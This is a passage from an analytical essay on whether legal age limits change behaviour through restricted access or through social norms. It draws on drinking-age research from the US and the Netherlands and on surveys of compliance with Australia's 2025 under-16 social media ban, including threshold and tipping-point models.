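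McCloskey claims that a widely broken limit can change what teenagers do, and that it is useful because families learn from it what is acceptable. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second. A drinking age also requires shops to refuse to sell beer to underage teenagers, which could reduce drinking without changing anyone's opinion of it.

### Drinking and deaths at the 21st birthday

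Every American state sets the drinking age at 21. In a 2025 survey, 41 per cent of 12th graders (mostly aged 17 or 18), 24 per cent of 10th graders and 11 per cent of 8th graders reported drinking alcohol in the past year (NIDA's *Reported use of most drugs remains low among U.S. teens*). William DeJong, a public health professor who led a review of the research, told a student newspaper that the law is "not enforced very vigorously and is widely violated" but still reduces deaths and injuries (The Daily Free Press' *Legal drinking age of 21 saves lives study suggests* (2014)).

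The clearest evidence comes from comparing people just under 21 with people just over it. The two groups are alike in almost every way, except that only the older one can legally buy alcohol. *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2007) uses this comparison and finds that the number of days people drink rises by 21 per cent at the 21st birthday, and the death rate by 9 per cent. Deaths in motor accidents rise by 14 per cent, suicides by 15 per cent, and deaths from alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related causes by 30 per cent. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2017) finds that emergency department visits also rise, by about 71 a year for every 10,000 people.

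The comparison would be misleading if something else also changed at 21. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* points out that some people finish their education or start full-time work around that age. But they don't all do so on their 21st birthday, so this is unlikely to produce a sudden jump.

### What happened when states changed their limits

Thirty states lowered their drinking age from 21 to 18 between 1970 and 1976. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, and by the end of 1988 all of those states had raised it. According to a review cited in *Environmental and Contextual Considerations*, alcohol-related crashes rose 10 per cent when states lowered the age, and crashes among people under 21 fell 16 per cent when states raised it.

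The effect on drinking itself looks smaller. Miron and Tetelbaum, in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, report two estimates from studies that compared states over time. Thomas Dee found in 1999 that moving away from a limit of 18 reduced heavy drinking among teenagers by 8.4 per cent, and Carpenter and others found in 2007 that higher limits reduced drinking by about 4 per cent. Both studies may overstate the effect because they relied on teenagers' own reports, and teenagers may be less willing to admit to drinking once it is illegal. But the 2007 study may understate the effect on people aged 18 to 20, because it surveyed high school seniors, many of whom were too young to buy alcohol even where the limit was 18.

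Miron and Tetelbaum doubt that the higher drinking age saved many lives. They first reproduced the usual result, a fall of about 11 per cent in traffic deaths among people aged 18 to 20. Adding controls such as miles driven reduced the estimate to 8 per cent. When they also left out Michigan, Illinois, Maryland and New Jersey, which had raised their drinking ages before Congress acted, the estimate shrank to 3.5 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. In the early-adopting states, deaths fell by about 17 per cent in the year of the change, but a year or two later the reduction was only 5 per cent, which could be due to chance.

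Most researchers have reached a more favourable verdict. In *Examining the Intended and Unintended Impacts* (2021), Roodbeen, Dijkstra and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of traffic accidents, 30 of which found a significant fall after the drinking age was raised. The birthday comparison doesn't depend on which states acted first. According to Conversable Economist's *The case against reducing the drinking age* (2011), both this comparison and the evidence from state changes indicate that lowering the limit to 18 would cause about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 people in the affected age group. The law therefore very probably changes conduct, though estimates of its lasting effect on drinking are modest.

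If Miron and Tetelbaum are right that the effect faded, access is a more likely explanation than norms. They suggest that the new limit disrupted how people under 21 got alcohol, but that these young people soon found other ways to get it. A norm would more likely have strengthened as younger teenagers grew up with the limit. But the states that adopted the limit early may have done so because their residents were already angry about drunk driving. In that case, a change in norms could have produced both the law and part of the fall in deaths.

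### Why the birthday jump cannot separate them

A student who turns 21 on a Friday can buy a beer in any bar that day, when on Thursday she still needed a false identity card or an older friend to get one. She also stops risking a penalty, her drinking is no longer an offence that others might hold against her, and her friends may expect her to celebrate. Lane and colleagues found that people judge the sale of alcohol very differently on either side of a legal age, so approval may change as abruptly as access. The 21 per cent jump is the combined effect of easier access, the end of the penalty, and any change in approval or expectations.

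The jump does help rule out some explanations. The student hasn't learned anything new about alcohol's dangers since Thursday, so new information can't explain it. Birthday parties can't explain much of it either, because the rise in road deaths shows up in trend lines fitted to people aged 21 to 23, not just in a spike on the day. Parents' rules probably matter less at 21 than at 16, since many people of 21 have left home. And where most people drink before they are 21, it is hard to believe that friends' disapproval turns to approval overnight. Access is therefore the more likely cause of most of the jump, but this argument rests on plausibility, because the death records don't include friends' attitudes.

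The jump also doesn't capture any norm that affects people on both sides of the line. *Environmental and Contextual Considerations* describes a national study in which people who grew up with a drinking age of 21 still drank less than others between the ages of 21 and 25. They could legally drink by then, so neither access nor fear of punishment can directly explain the difference. They may have had different ideas about drinking, or they may have drunk less at 19, when alcohol was hard to get, and so never formed the habit.

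### What a refusal at the counter costs

The Netherlands raised the age for buying beer and wine from 16 to 18 on 1 January 2014 and increased the fine for a small business's first offence from 450 to 1,360 euros. De Weerd, van Kippersluis and colleagues (2024), in *Alcoholconsumptie jongeren niet extra afgenomen na verhoging minimumleeftijd*, collected results from official tests in which teenagers tried to buy alcohol from shops and bars. Testers aged 17 succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts in 2015 and 55 per cent in 2016. In 2022, testers aged 16 and 17 succeeded in 60 per cent.

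If each attempt is independent, a teenager who succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. With a success rate of 60 per cent, that comes to

1 / 0.6 = 1.7 attempts

so the new limit cost a 17-year-old less than one extra visit to a shop. The true cost may be lower still, because teenagers learn which shops don't ask, although an embarrassing refusal may put some of them off altogether. The change was greater for 15-year-olds, who were already too young to buy alcohol. Their success rate fell from 53 per cent in 2013 to 26 per cent in 2016, which raised the average number of attempts from 1.9 to 3.8. Presumably a 15-year-old can pass for 16 more easily than for 18, and the larger fine also gave sellers more reason to check.

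American teenagers seem to have lost more of their access to shops. *Impact of Drinking Age Law* reports that alcohol purchases by 19- and 20-year-olds in New York State were 70 per cent lower in 1996 than in 1985, the year the limit rose to 21. Drinking probably didn't fall nearly as far, because teenagers found other suppliers. Roodbeen and colleagues describe studies in which teenagers bought less alcohol after the age limit rose but got more at parties or by asking others to buy it for them.

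Distance offers a better test of access. While some states still had lower limits, teenagers could drive across a border to drink. Roodbeen and colleagues cite a study which found that a higher limit reduced under-age drivers' risk of a fatal accident only in counties more than 25 miles from a state with a lower limit. Teenagers 10 miles from the border lived under the same law as those 50 miles away, and there is no obvious reason why their parents would have approved of drinking more, but they had a shorter drive to get a beer. However, the study measured accidents, and teenagers who cross a border to drink also have to drive home, so the limit may have reduced drinking near the border without making the roads safer.

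Tougher enforcement seems to help as well. Another study in the same review linked stronger laws against using false identity cards to a 7.3 per cent fall in the number of under-21 drivers in fatal crashes who had been drinking. Such laws make alcohol harder to buy, but they also raise the expected penalty for trying. Police and inspectors told other researchers that they enforced the drinking age only sporadically because they had too few staff and more urgent work.

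Access and norms are harder to tell apart when teenagers rely on other people for alcohol. Suppose a 17-year-old asks his older brother to buy him beer, and the brother refuses. The refusal makes beer harder to get, but it reflects a norm effect if the new age limit persuaded the brother that buying it would be wrong, or the expected sanction if he feared a fine for supplying a minor. Parents are in the same position, and researchers have asked teenagers about them.

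### Dutch parents followed the law, but their children didn't

De Weerd and colleagues used surveys of about 30,000 Dutch pupils to compare those just under 16 with those just over. Turning 16 made it legal to buy beer and wine before 2014 but made no legal difference afterwards. The table shows how much each answer changed at the 16th birthday, in percentage points.

| Pupil's answer | 2003–2013, legal age 16 | 2015–2019, legal age 18 |
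|---|---|---|
| Parents allow a glass at home | +12 | −2 |
| Parents allow drinking at a party | +9 | −3 |
| Alcohol is "very easy" to get | +11 | −6 |
| Alcohol is "easy" or "very easy" to get | +2 | −3 |
| Five or more drinks on a weekend day is harmful | +4 | −3 |
| Drank in the past four weeks | 0 | +2 |

Only the jumps of 12, 9 and 11 points were statistically significant. The first two are good evidence for McCloskey's idea that parents use the legal age to set their own rules. Parents gave permission at 16 while 16 was the legal age, and the jump disappeared when the law changed. Roodbeen and colleagues report similar findings from other studies, in which young people's sense of their parents' approval was tied to whether they could legally drink rather than to their age. The idea of a warning label has less support, since pupils' views of harm did not change at the legal age, though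 the survey didn't ask parents about harm.

Drinking, however, did not jump at 16 under either law. Before 2014, parental approval rose sharply at that age while access improved only a little, from easy to very easy, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the norm. The lack of a jump doesn't prove that parents' approval has no effect. Only about one pupil in eight gained permission to drink at home on turning 16, and many of them were probably drinking already. If one in six of those who gained permission started to drink as a result, the share of pupils who drink would rise by 2 percentage points, which the survey could easily miss.

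In Austria, where the limit is also 16, a 2022 study did find that drinking rises at that age, especially among boys and children from poorer families. The results may differ because Dutch 15-year-olds could already buy alcohol in about half of their attempts, so turning 16 changed little for them. If so, this again suggests that access matters more than approval, though de Weerd and colleagues did not compare how strictly sellers in the two countries check ages.

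Comparisons between neighbouring countries provide limited evidence of what a drinking age changes. *Associations between individual and environmental factors and adolescent substance use* found broadly similar drinking in the border regions of the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany, although the Dutch limit is 18 and the other two countries allow beer and wine at 16. Dutch teenagers near a border can buy beer on the other side, so there is good reason to expect no difference. Teenagers whose friends drank were far more likely to binge, with odds more than nine times as high in the Netherlands. But friends supply beer as well as social pressure, and teenagers who like drinking tend to choose friends who do too.

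### Does forbidding alcohol make it more attractive?

In 2008 a group of college presidents launched the Amethyst Initiative, a public call to reconsider the American drinking age of 21. More than 100 presidents and other officials eventually signed it. A central argument, according to *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2011), is that a limit of 21 leads to more dangerous drinking than a lower one would. In the popular version of this argument, teenagers want alcohol because they can't have it.

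People drink on more days after their 21st birthday, and more of them die. If the ban mainly made alcohol more appealing, they should lose interest when it becomes legal. A defender of that theory could reply that they are making up for years of waiting, so the ban itself causes the jump. Miron and Tetelbaum raise a related doubt, that drinking and deaths might rise at whatever age people suddenly gained access. But people who had to wait until 21 also drank less between 21 and 25, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that waiting makes them keener to drink.

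A more modest version of the objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a limit may persuade cautious teenagers to abstain while the rest drink out of sight, where no adult will step in. Roodbeen and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which 16- and 17-year-olds did more of their drinking hidden on private property after 2014. *Age at First Alcohol Use as a Possible Risk Factor* reports that the number of Dutch minors who have ever drunk alcohol has fallen since then, but hospital admissions of adolescents for acute intoxication have risen. Friends or parents may have become quicker to call an ambulance, so the rise in admissions doesn't prove that drinking became more dangerous.

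Miron and Tetelbaum also found that deaths among drivers aged 17 and under were 7 to 10 per cent higher in states with a drinking age above 18. One explanation they offer is that a 17-year-old may be willing to obey the law for one year, until 18, but not for four, until 21. They also suggest that the police had less time to watch 17-year-olds once they had to watch 20-year-olds too. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. For young people as a whole, the evidence still points to less drinking and fewer deaths under a higher drinking age.

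### Most of the decline in teenage drinking had other causes

American teenagers drink far less than they used to, but most of the fall came after the law had stopped changing. In 1980, 88 per cent of high school seniors had drunk alcohol in the past year, and in 1997 it was 75 per cent, according to *Preventing Impaired Driving*. University of Michigan's *Missing rebound* puts the figure for 2024 at 42 per cent, and it was 41 per cent in 2025. About 34 points of the 47-point fall came after 1997, by which time every state had had a limit of 21 for at least nine years. The law alone cannot explain even the earlier fall of 13 points, because an effect of 4 per cent, the estimate from the 2007 study, would account for less than a third of it.

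An American law from the 1980s can hardly be the main reason American teenagers drink less, because teenagers in many other countries, including Australia, Estonia, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, began to drink less at around the same time. The law could still have set off a slow change in norms that continued long after 1997.

In the Netherlands, drinking among young teenagers began to decline a decade before the drinking age rose. De Weerd and colleagues report that 65 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds had drunk alcohol in the past four weeks in 2003, but only 35 per cent in 2013. The decline did not speed up between 2013 and 2015, although some families may have responded early, since the lower house of parliament approved the new limit in February 2013. They conclude that the law followed the trend rather than accelerating it.

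Parents seem to have played an important part in that trend. From 2006, Dutch campaigns encouraged them to set strict rules about alcohol, particularly for children under 16. *Trends in adolescent alcohol use in the Netherlands, 1992–2015* (de Looze, van Dorsselaer and colleagues, 2017) used pupils' reports of their parents' rules and found that the rules became much stricter between 2007 and 2015, which statistically explained part of the fall in drinking. Drinking also fell more among 12- to 15-year-olds than among 16-year-olds, and more in academic schools than in vocational ones. De Looze and colleagues had predicted both patterns, because the campaigns concentrated on parents of under-16s and better-educated families tend to pick up health messages faster. Harder access to alcohol alone would not obviously explain why drinking fell more in academic schools.

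This is the best evidence here that disapproval can reduce teenage drinking, and it comes mostly from a period when the legal age stayed the same. It is still a correlation, and parents may find it easier to be strict when fewer of their children's friends drink. Many parents probably also became stricter because they had learned that alcohol harms young people, even if their children were responding to the disapproval and not to that information.

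### From beer to social media

The drinking age is a weaker precedent for technology than McCloskey suggests, because much of its effect probably comes from age checks at the point of sale. A teenager who wants beer every weekend has to get past a seller, or persuade someone older to buy it, each time. A social media account needs to be opened only once, and a teenager who borrows an older sister's account may never have their age checked. The platform would have to keep checking who was using each account to make access similarly difficult.

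Parents' use of the legal age as a guide could carry over to social media more easily, since parents who are unsure when to allow it need a number as much as those who are unsure about beer. The Dutch surveys suggest that a legal limit can change household rules even when sellers often ignore it, but they give less reason to expect that children will follow those rules. Parents may also find a rule about an app harder to enforce, because they can smell beer on a child but can't tell what she was looking at in her bedroom.

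McCloskey's case is stronger if the limit comes with a campaign. The Dutch campaigners built on an age limit already in law, and parents became stricter while shops were still selling to about half of the 15-year-olds who tried to buy alcohol. It is unknown whether parents would have listened as readily to an age the campaigners picked themselves, because the Netherlands had a legal limit throughout.

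## How many must comply before others follow: Australia's under-16 social media ban

Social media is more valuable to each user when more of their friends use it, so a teenager's willingness to obey a ban depends heavily on how many others obey it. Unlike giving up beer, leaving Instagram may keep a teenager from going to a party because they never hear about it.

McAdams's focal-point theory suggests how a law could help. When people want their choices to fit together, a public announcement can settle which option they pick, because everyone knows that the others have heard it too. A rule to drive on the left needs few police, since drivers who break it risk hitting oncoming traffic.

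McAdams and Janice Nadler tested the theory in a 2005 laboratory experiment, using a game much like the one between the smoker and the non-smoker. A message that pointed to one outcome made that outcome more common, even though players faced no punishment for ignoring it and even when they could see that a random device had picked it. Messages from another participant had a significantly larger effect than those from the random device only if that participant had earned the role on merit. This is good evidence that an announcement can coordinate people without threats or authority, at least in a game where they have little else to guide them.

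A social media ban could work in the same way. Suppose five friends would each happily quit TikTok if the other four did, but nobody wants to go first. A law with a starting date gives them a day to leave together. This works only if the friends want to leave and each expects the others to act on the law. Most teenagers probably don't want to leave. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) cites an American survey in which 32 per cent of teenagers, but 73 per cent of parents, preferred a world without social media for the teenager. Whether friends expect each other to act on the law depends on how many others must leave before each person will.

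### Thresholds and tipping points

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model in which each person joins in once enough others have. The number or share they require is their threshold. In a group of ten friends, the first might leave social media regardless, the second once one other has left, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Each departure triggers the next until all ten have left. But if the second friend needs two others to leave first, only the first friend leaves, even though the average threshold has risen just from 4.5 to 4.6.

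For a larger population, let x be the share of people complying and F(x) the share whose threshold is met at that level. Compliance rises when F(x) is greater than x, because more people are willing to comply than currently do, and falls when F(x) is less than x. Suppose that 10 per cent of teenagers comply whatever others do, 15 per cent need to see 40 per cent complying, 55 per cent need to see 60 per cent, and 20 per cent never comply.

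| Current compliance, x | Share whose threshold is met, F(x) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Compliance stays put |
| 40% | 25% | Compliance falls back to 10% |
| 60% | 80% | Compliance rises to 80% |
| 80% | 80% | Compliance stays put |

The tipping point here is 60 per cent. Once compliance reached that level, the government could stop pushing, but if it relaxed at 55 per cent, compliance would collapse. Some populations have no tipping point. If F(x) is below x at every level above the lowest stable one, compliance falls back to that level however high the government pushes it.

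### What Bursztyn and colleagues found

Australia's ban took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so face penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but teenagers and parents face none. Parents can't exempt their children from the ban, though children can still watch videos without logging in.

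Bursztyn and colleagues, a team that includes Cass Sunstein, surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and early April 2026. Of the 228 who were 14 or 15, 63.8 per cent had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1 per cent of those aged 16 to 18. Treating the older group as a guide to what the younger one would have done without a ban, they estimated compliance as

1 − 63.8 / 87.1 = 0.27

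or 27 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on that comparison. Among the older teenagers, use fell from 91 per cent at 18 to 81 per cent at 16. If it kept falling by 5 points a year at younger ages, about 74 per cent of the banned group would have used the platforms anyway, and compliance would be only about 14 per cent. But 97.5 per cent of a sample of Americans aged 14 and 15 used them, and with that comparison compliance comes to 35 per cent.

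Teenagers might also have hidden their use, so survey respondents were asked to roll a die in private, answer "yes" on a 1 and "no" on a 6, and otherwise tell the truth. No individual answer reveals whether that person uses the platforms, but the answers together give an estimate of the share who do, which was 64.5 per cent. Some respondents probably misunderstood the instructions, as people often do with this method. Still, the close match with teenagers' direct answers suggests that they saw little reason to hide that they were still on the platforms.

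Only 22 per cent of the banned teenagers believed that they could face personal consequences. The ban had hardly made access harder either, since 75 per cent thought the restrictions were easy to get around and 64 per cent had not had an account removed. The teenagers knew of workarounds such as lying when asked to verify their age, giving a false birth date at sign-up and borrowing a relative's account.

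Friends seem to matter more. Among those still using the platforms, 52 per cent gave at least one social reason, such as friends who were still there or fear of missing out. Of teenagers who thought all five of their closest friends still used a banned platform, 86 per cent did so themselves, compared with 15 per cent of those who thought none did. The correlation is strong, but teenagers who dislike social media may choose friends who feel the same, and some may guess their friends' habits from their own.

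### Would compliance erode?

In a second survey, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 328 teenagers directly what share of people their age would have to stop using social media before they would stop too. The average threshold was 68 per cent. Banned teenagers believed on average that 30 per cent of people their age had stopped because of the ban, close to the estimated 27 per cent who had. Teenagers had therefore heard the announcement but mostly didn't expect others to act on it.

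The survey also asked those who had stopped whether they would eventually go back if they learned that only 33 per cent of their peers had stopped. About 42 per cent said they would. If 42 per cent of the compliers left, the remaining share would be

0.27 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.16

or roughly the 15 per cent that Bursztyn and colleagues give. Separately, they plotted F(x) from the stated thresholds and found that it met the line F(x) = x only once, also at about 15 per cent. They concluded that compliance was more likely to fall than to rise.

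This conclusion is less certain than the agreement between the two figures suggests. The 68 per cent average and the curve both come from a question about what "a typical person your age" would need. When teenagers answered for themselves, the averages were slightly lower, at 62 or 63 per cent, but the stable level changed much more.

| Whose behaviour the teenager was told to consider | Respondents | Average threshold | Stable level of compliance |
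|---|---|---|---|
| People their age | 43 | 62% | 28% |
| Students in their grade | 40 | 63% | 15% |
| People their age at their school | 46 | 63% | 26% |
| What a typical person would need | 129 | 68% | 16% |

In two of the three versions that asked about the teenager's own threshold, compliance was already at about its stable level, so it would not be expected to fall. Each group had around 43 people, so both the differences between groups and the prediction that compliance will erode may be due to chance.

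The compliers' answers also fit the model poorly. On average they believed that 45 per cent of their peers had stopped, but said they needed 60 per cent to stop before they would. By that standard, many of them would not have been complying. Some presumably had strict parents or had lost their accounts, and those reasons would still apply after they learned how few others had quit. Teenagers who told the survey they would go back may also have predicted their own behaviour wrongly.

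Sunstein's *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law* claims that Australia needs to reach a tipping point of about 70 per cent. This claim is weaker still, because an average threshold is not a tipping point, as the ten friends illustrate. In all four versions of the question, the curve has only one stable level, and it is low. Half of respondents gave thresholds of at least 70 to 80 per cent, depending on the version, so if 70 per cent of teenagers left, only about half or fewer would see enough others gone to want to stay away. On these answers, the ban has no tipping point, and high compliance would last only if something else sustained it or the thresholds changed.

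The figures also vary between accounts of the research. The average threshold is around three-quarters in the April paper's introduction and in Sunstein's account, but two-thirds in the paper's abstract. In a policy brief from June 2026, Bursztyn and colleagues report on roughly 2,000 teenagers, with compliance at about 25 per cent and a stable level in the low single digits. Compliance was similar in April, but the share of banned teenagers who had used a platform in the past week rose from 63.8 per cent in April to about three-quarters in the brief. For compliance to remain at 25 per cent, use in the older comparison group must have been close to 100 per cent. The share who believed in personal consequences also halved, to about one in ten.

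Two members of the team declared a financial interest in NOMO Technologies, which develops digital wellness tools. Leonardo Bursztyn founded and runs the company, Angela Duckworth advises it, and both own shares. They say the company had no role in the research. Their paper suggests time limits as an alternative to bans, and reports that 72 per cent of under-16s would prefer an app that limits their use. The question offered only that app or the ban, so teenagers who wanted neither had to pick one. None of this is a reason to doubt the compliance figures, which can be checked against other surveys.

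### Why other surveys found a smaller effect

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the ban until March and April 2026. The share who had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks fell from 86 to 81 per cent (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) covers 436 young people aged 12 to 16, of whom 408 responded again after three months.

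| Survey | Ages | Measure | Comparison | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | 10–15 | Used a restricted platform in past four weeks | 85.9% before | 81.5% |
| eSafety | 10–15 | Had an account and had used it in past four weeks | 52.4% before | 42.1% |
| Barnes and colleagues | 12–13 | Used a restricted platform in past week | 95% before | 86% |
| Barnes and colleagues | 14–15 | Used a restricted platform in past week | 98% before | 89% |
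| Bursztyn and colleagues | 14–15 | Used a restricted platform in past week | 87.1% of ages 16–18 | 63.8% |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the surveys counted. The law restricts accounts rather than viewing, but eSafety's survey counts a child as a user if they watch one YouTube video in a month without logging in. The share of children with a YouTube account fell from 33 to 23 per cent, while the smaller fall in YouTube use was not statistically significant. About 13 per cent of children had an account before the ban and none afterwards, but most of them (10 per cent of all children) kept using a restricted platform without one. Another 5 per cent had an account after the ban but not before.

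The choice of comparison also affects the estimates. eSafety and Barnes and colleagues surveyed the same children before and after the ban, which removes lasting differences between age groups. But use normally rises as children get older, so comparing them over time may slightly understate the ban's effect. Bursztyn and colleagues had no survey from before the ban, so they used older teenagers as the comparison group.

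Even so, definitions can't explain why 89 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds used the platforms in one survey and 64 per cent in another, since both surveys asked about the past week and covered the same ten platforms. The samples probably differ. Barnes and colleagues recruited partly through advertisements on social media, which would attract families who use it, and two-thirds of their participants lived in New South Wales. Their participants aged 16 and over also used the platforms more than the older teenagers in the other study (96 per cent against 87). The three-quarters reported in the June policy brief lies about midway between the two figures for 14- and 15-year-olds. A reasonable reading is that the ban reduced use in this age group by roughly a tenth to a quarter, though accepting the higher figure requires more trust in the comparison group.

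Barnes and colleagues also looked for a sudden change in daily use at the 16th birthday, the method that worked well for the drinking age. They found none, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. They had planned the study to detect a difference of 45 percentage points, and only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to be included. The estimated difference was 5 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83. A simpler comparison is more informative. Daily social media use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those 16 and over, though the older group had only 100 people.

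Later evidence is consistent with these findings. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reported a commercial survey from June in which 78 per cent of under-16s still used social media and only 31 per cent had ever had their face scanned to check their age. eSafety questioned families again in June and July, and both eSafety and Barnes and colleagues planned further surveys for the end of the year.

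### Beliefs moved more than behaviour

Bursztyn and colleagues write that the social environment has barely changed, but they had no earlier survey for comparison. eSafety, which had one, found that the share of children who believed that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85 to 74 per cent, and the share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43 to 36 per cent. The share of parents who agreed that accounts were common in their child's peer group fell from 73 to 60 per cent.

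This is direct evidence of a shift in a descriptive norm, and the shift was larger than the fall in use. The ban may have caused it, but eSafety points out that news coverage and conversations at school and at home could also have done so. Children may also have become more discreet. Among parents whose children had used social media in the past month, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23 to 33 per cent. If children also hide their use from classmates, the norm could weaken even if use stays the same, at least until the classmates find out.

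Three months into the ban, children thought on average that 13.6 was the right age for an account, close to the minimum of 13 that most platforms had before the ban. eSafety hadn't asked this question earlier, so nobody knows whether the average had changed.

Platforms closed enough accounts to explain the whole fall in accounts, even if norms had no effect. About 35 per cent of the children who had an account before the ban, or around 156, reported that a platform had closed one because of the law. Only about a hundred went from having an account to having none. Norms may have influenced which children opened a new account after a closure.

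Half of the children who still had accounts said one reason was that a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age. Thirty-seven per cent had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18 per cent had passed an age check that got their age wrong. Only 7 per cent had used a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. Most of these children evidently did not need a sophisticated workaround, so the ban's poor results are weak evidence that teenagers would defy a law that was harder to avoid.

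### Popular teenagers and smokers who quit together

Who complies may matter as much as how many do. In the second survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44 per cent of teenagers thought that those who obeyed the ban were less popular than those who didn't, 51 per cent thought them equally popular, and 5 per cent thought them more popular. The esteem model predicts that compliance brings honour when few people comply, but this assumes that onlookers see compliance as a sign of good character. They may instead think that a teenager who leaves Snapchat has strict parents or few friends.

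Bursztyn and colleagues also found that banned teenagers still on the platforms had about twice as many Instagram followers as those who had left (438 against 226). This is poor evidence that those who stayed were more popular, because people gain followers by using Instagram.

The popularity of the teenagers who comply affects how many others follow, even when everyone's threshold stays the same. Suppose that 20 per cent of teenagers comply regardless, 20 per cent never do, and the thresholds of the rest are spread evenly in between. If everyone has the same influence, compliance settles at 50 per cent. If influence rises steadily with reluctance, so that the most reluctant teenager counts for three times as much as the most willing, compliance settles at 33 per cent, because the third who comply carry only 22 per cent of the influence. If the most willing teenager instead counts for three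 times as much as the most reluctant, compliance settles at 67 per cent.

Smoking followed the more favourable pattern. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, which found that connected groups of smokers quit together and that those who continued drifted to the edges of their social networks. Higher-status smokers also tended to quit first. This made smoking look worse to those who still smoked. With Instagram today, a teenager who leaves may be the one who becomes isolated.

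The comparison with smoking is useful but not quite fair to the ban. The change among smokers took decades, with help from taxes and health campaigns, and little of it would have been visible after four months. Leaving a platform also cuts off some contact with friends, which quitting smoking does not. In the Australian survey, those who complied found it harder to keep up with friends and felt more bored, although they also reported spending more time with family and friends in person. Quitting as a group would remove much of this disadvantage, which is why Bursztyn and colleagues suggest setting the limit by school grade. At present, 15-year-olds estimate that nearly four in ten of their classmates are 16 or older and so can use the platforms openly.

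### A rule that teenagers never see anyone keep

Bursztyn and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the law's focus on companies. The law signals what teenagers ought to do, but they see their friends posting as before. Teenagers aren't punished for staying on social media, so no penalty marks continued use as wrong. When someone leaves, friends can't tell whether the person chose to obey or failed an age check. Removing accounts can still reduce use, but it gives teenagers few examples of voluntary compliance to copy.

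This explanation is plausible, but we can't test it with the surveys, because no similar country fined the teenagers themselves. Enforcing the rule against companies also can't be the whole problem, since smoking bans that fined the bar often worked. But bars had customers who disliked smoke, whereas a teenager scrolling through TikTok on the bus is mostly seen by friends who do the same. Fining teenagers would make the rule more visible, but they might also comply just to avoid the fine, so any rise in compliance would be hard to attribute to norms.

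### Time, younger children, parents and fines

The Australian government responded to the early results by saying that raising the minimum age is "a cultural change that will take time", according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reported that officials also compare the ban to the drinking age. Four months is a short time for a cultural change. Seat belt use in Illinois roughly doubled over 17 years while the law stayed the same.

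Bursztyn and colleagues reply that waiting won't help by correcting mistaken beliefs, since teenagers already know roughly how many of their peers comply. They concede that they can't rule out a slower change in what teenagers value or consider wrong. Their evidence therefore counts against a quick correction of beliefs, which seems to have been the mechanism in the British lockdown, but it reveals little about changes over a decade.

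The ban is more likely to work for younger children. Those who have never had an account have no followers to lose, and may need fewer of their peers to stay off social media before they do too. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the law may help most with children under 8, who have yet to start using social media. But older teenagers will still be on the platforms when those children reach 14, and 5 per cent of children gained an account during the first months of the ban, so children can still get accounts despite it. Surveys can't show whether the ban worked better for today's younger children until they are teenagers.

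The ban has given parents a reason to refuse their children social media, and this seems to have eased the pressure on some of them. In eSafety's survey, the share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 23 to 17 per cent, with the clearest change among parents of children aged 10 to 12. About two-thirds of parents supported the ban both before and after it began. But parents' worry that their own child would be left out didn't fall, and 11 per cent of children who kept an account said that a parent had helped them get around the restriction. The reduced pressure on parents is itself a small norm effect, whether or not their children use social media any less.

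Stronger enforcement could raise compliance fastest. Australia has proposed doubling the maximum penalty and letting the regulator demand more evidence from companies (Telecompaper, *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for under-16 social media ban*). In October, Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) reported that the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. In November, the High Court heard challenges to the law (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026), and the government defended the ban there as a "modest" step (The Express Tribune, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*, 2026).

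There is some reason to expect fines to work. Barnes and colleagues cite British evidence that visits to pornographic websites fell by 30 to 50 per cent after age checks began. If Australian platforms closed most under-age accounts, popular teenagers would lose theirs too, and a 14-year-old who stayed off would miss much less. Use would fall at first because access was harder. A norm effect would appear later, if teenagers who could easily get back on stayed off because their friends had gone.

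## How widely broken rules weaken norms

Most Australian 14- and 15-year-olds still use social media despite the ban, so the ban has so far been weak rather than harmful. A widely broken rule can be worse than no rule if it makes people behave worse or leaves those who obey it worse off. This could happen because rule-breakers have reason not to report one another, only honest people bear the burden of complying, people treat a small penalty as the price of breaking the rule, or a show of compliance replaces actual compliance.

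### Why law-breakers keep quiet

Louis XIII outlawed duelling in France in 1626, and both he and Louis XIV executed officers who took part. Yet French officers fought about 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, with more than 4,000 deaths, according to figures cited in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014). Officials saw few duels and depended on participants and witnesses to report them. Parker (2014), in a Stanford news article about the research, writes that social norms discouraged bystanders from stepping in.

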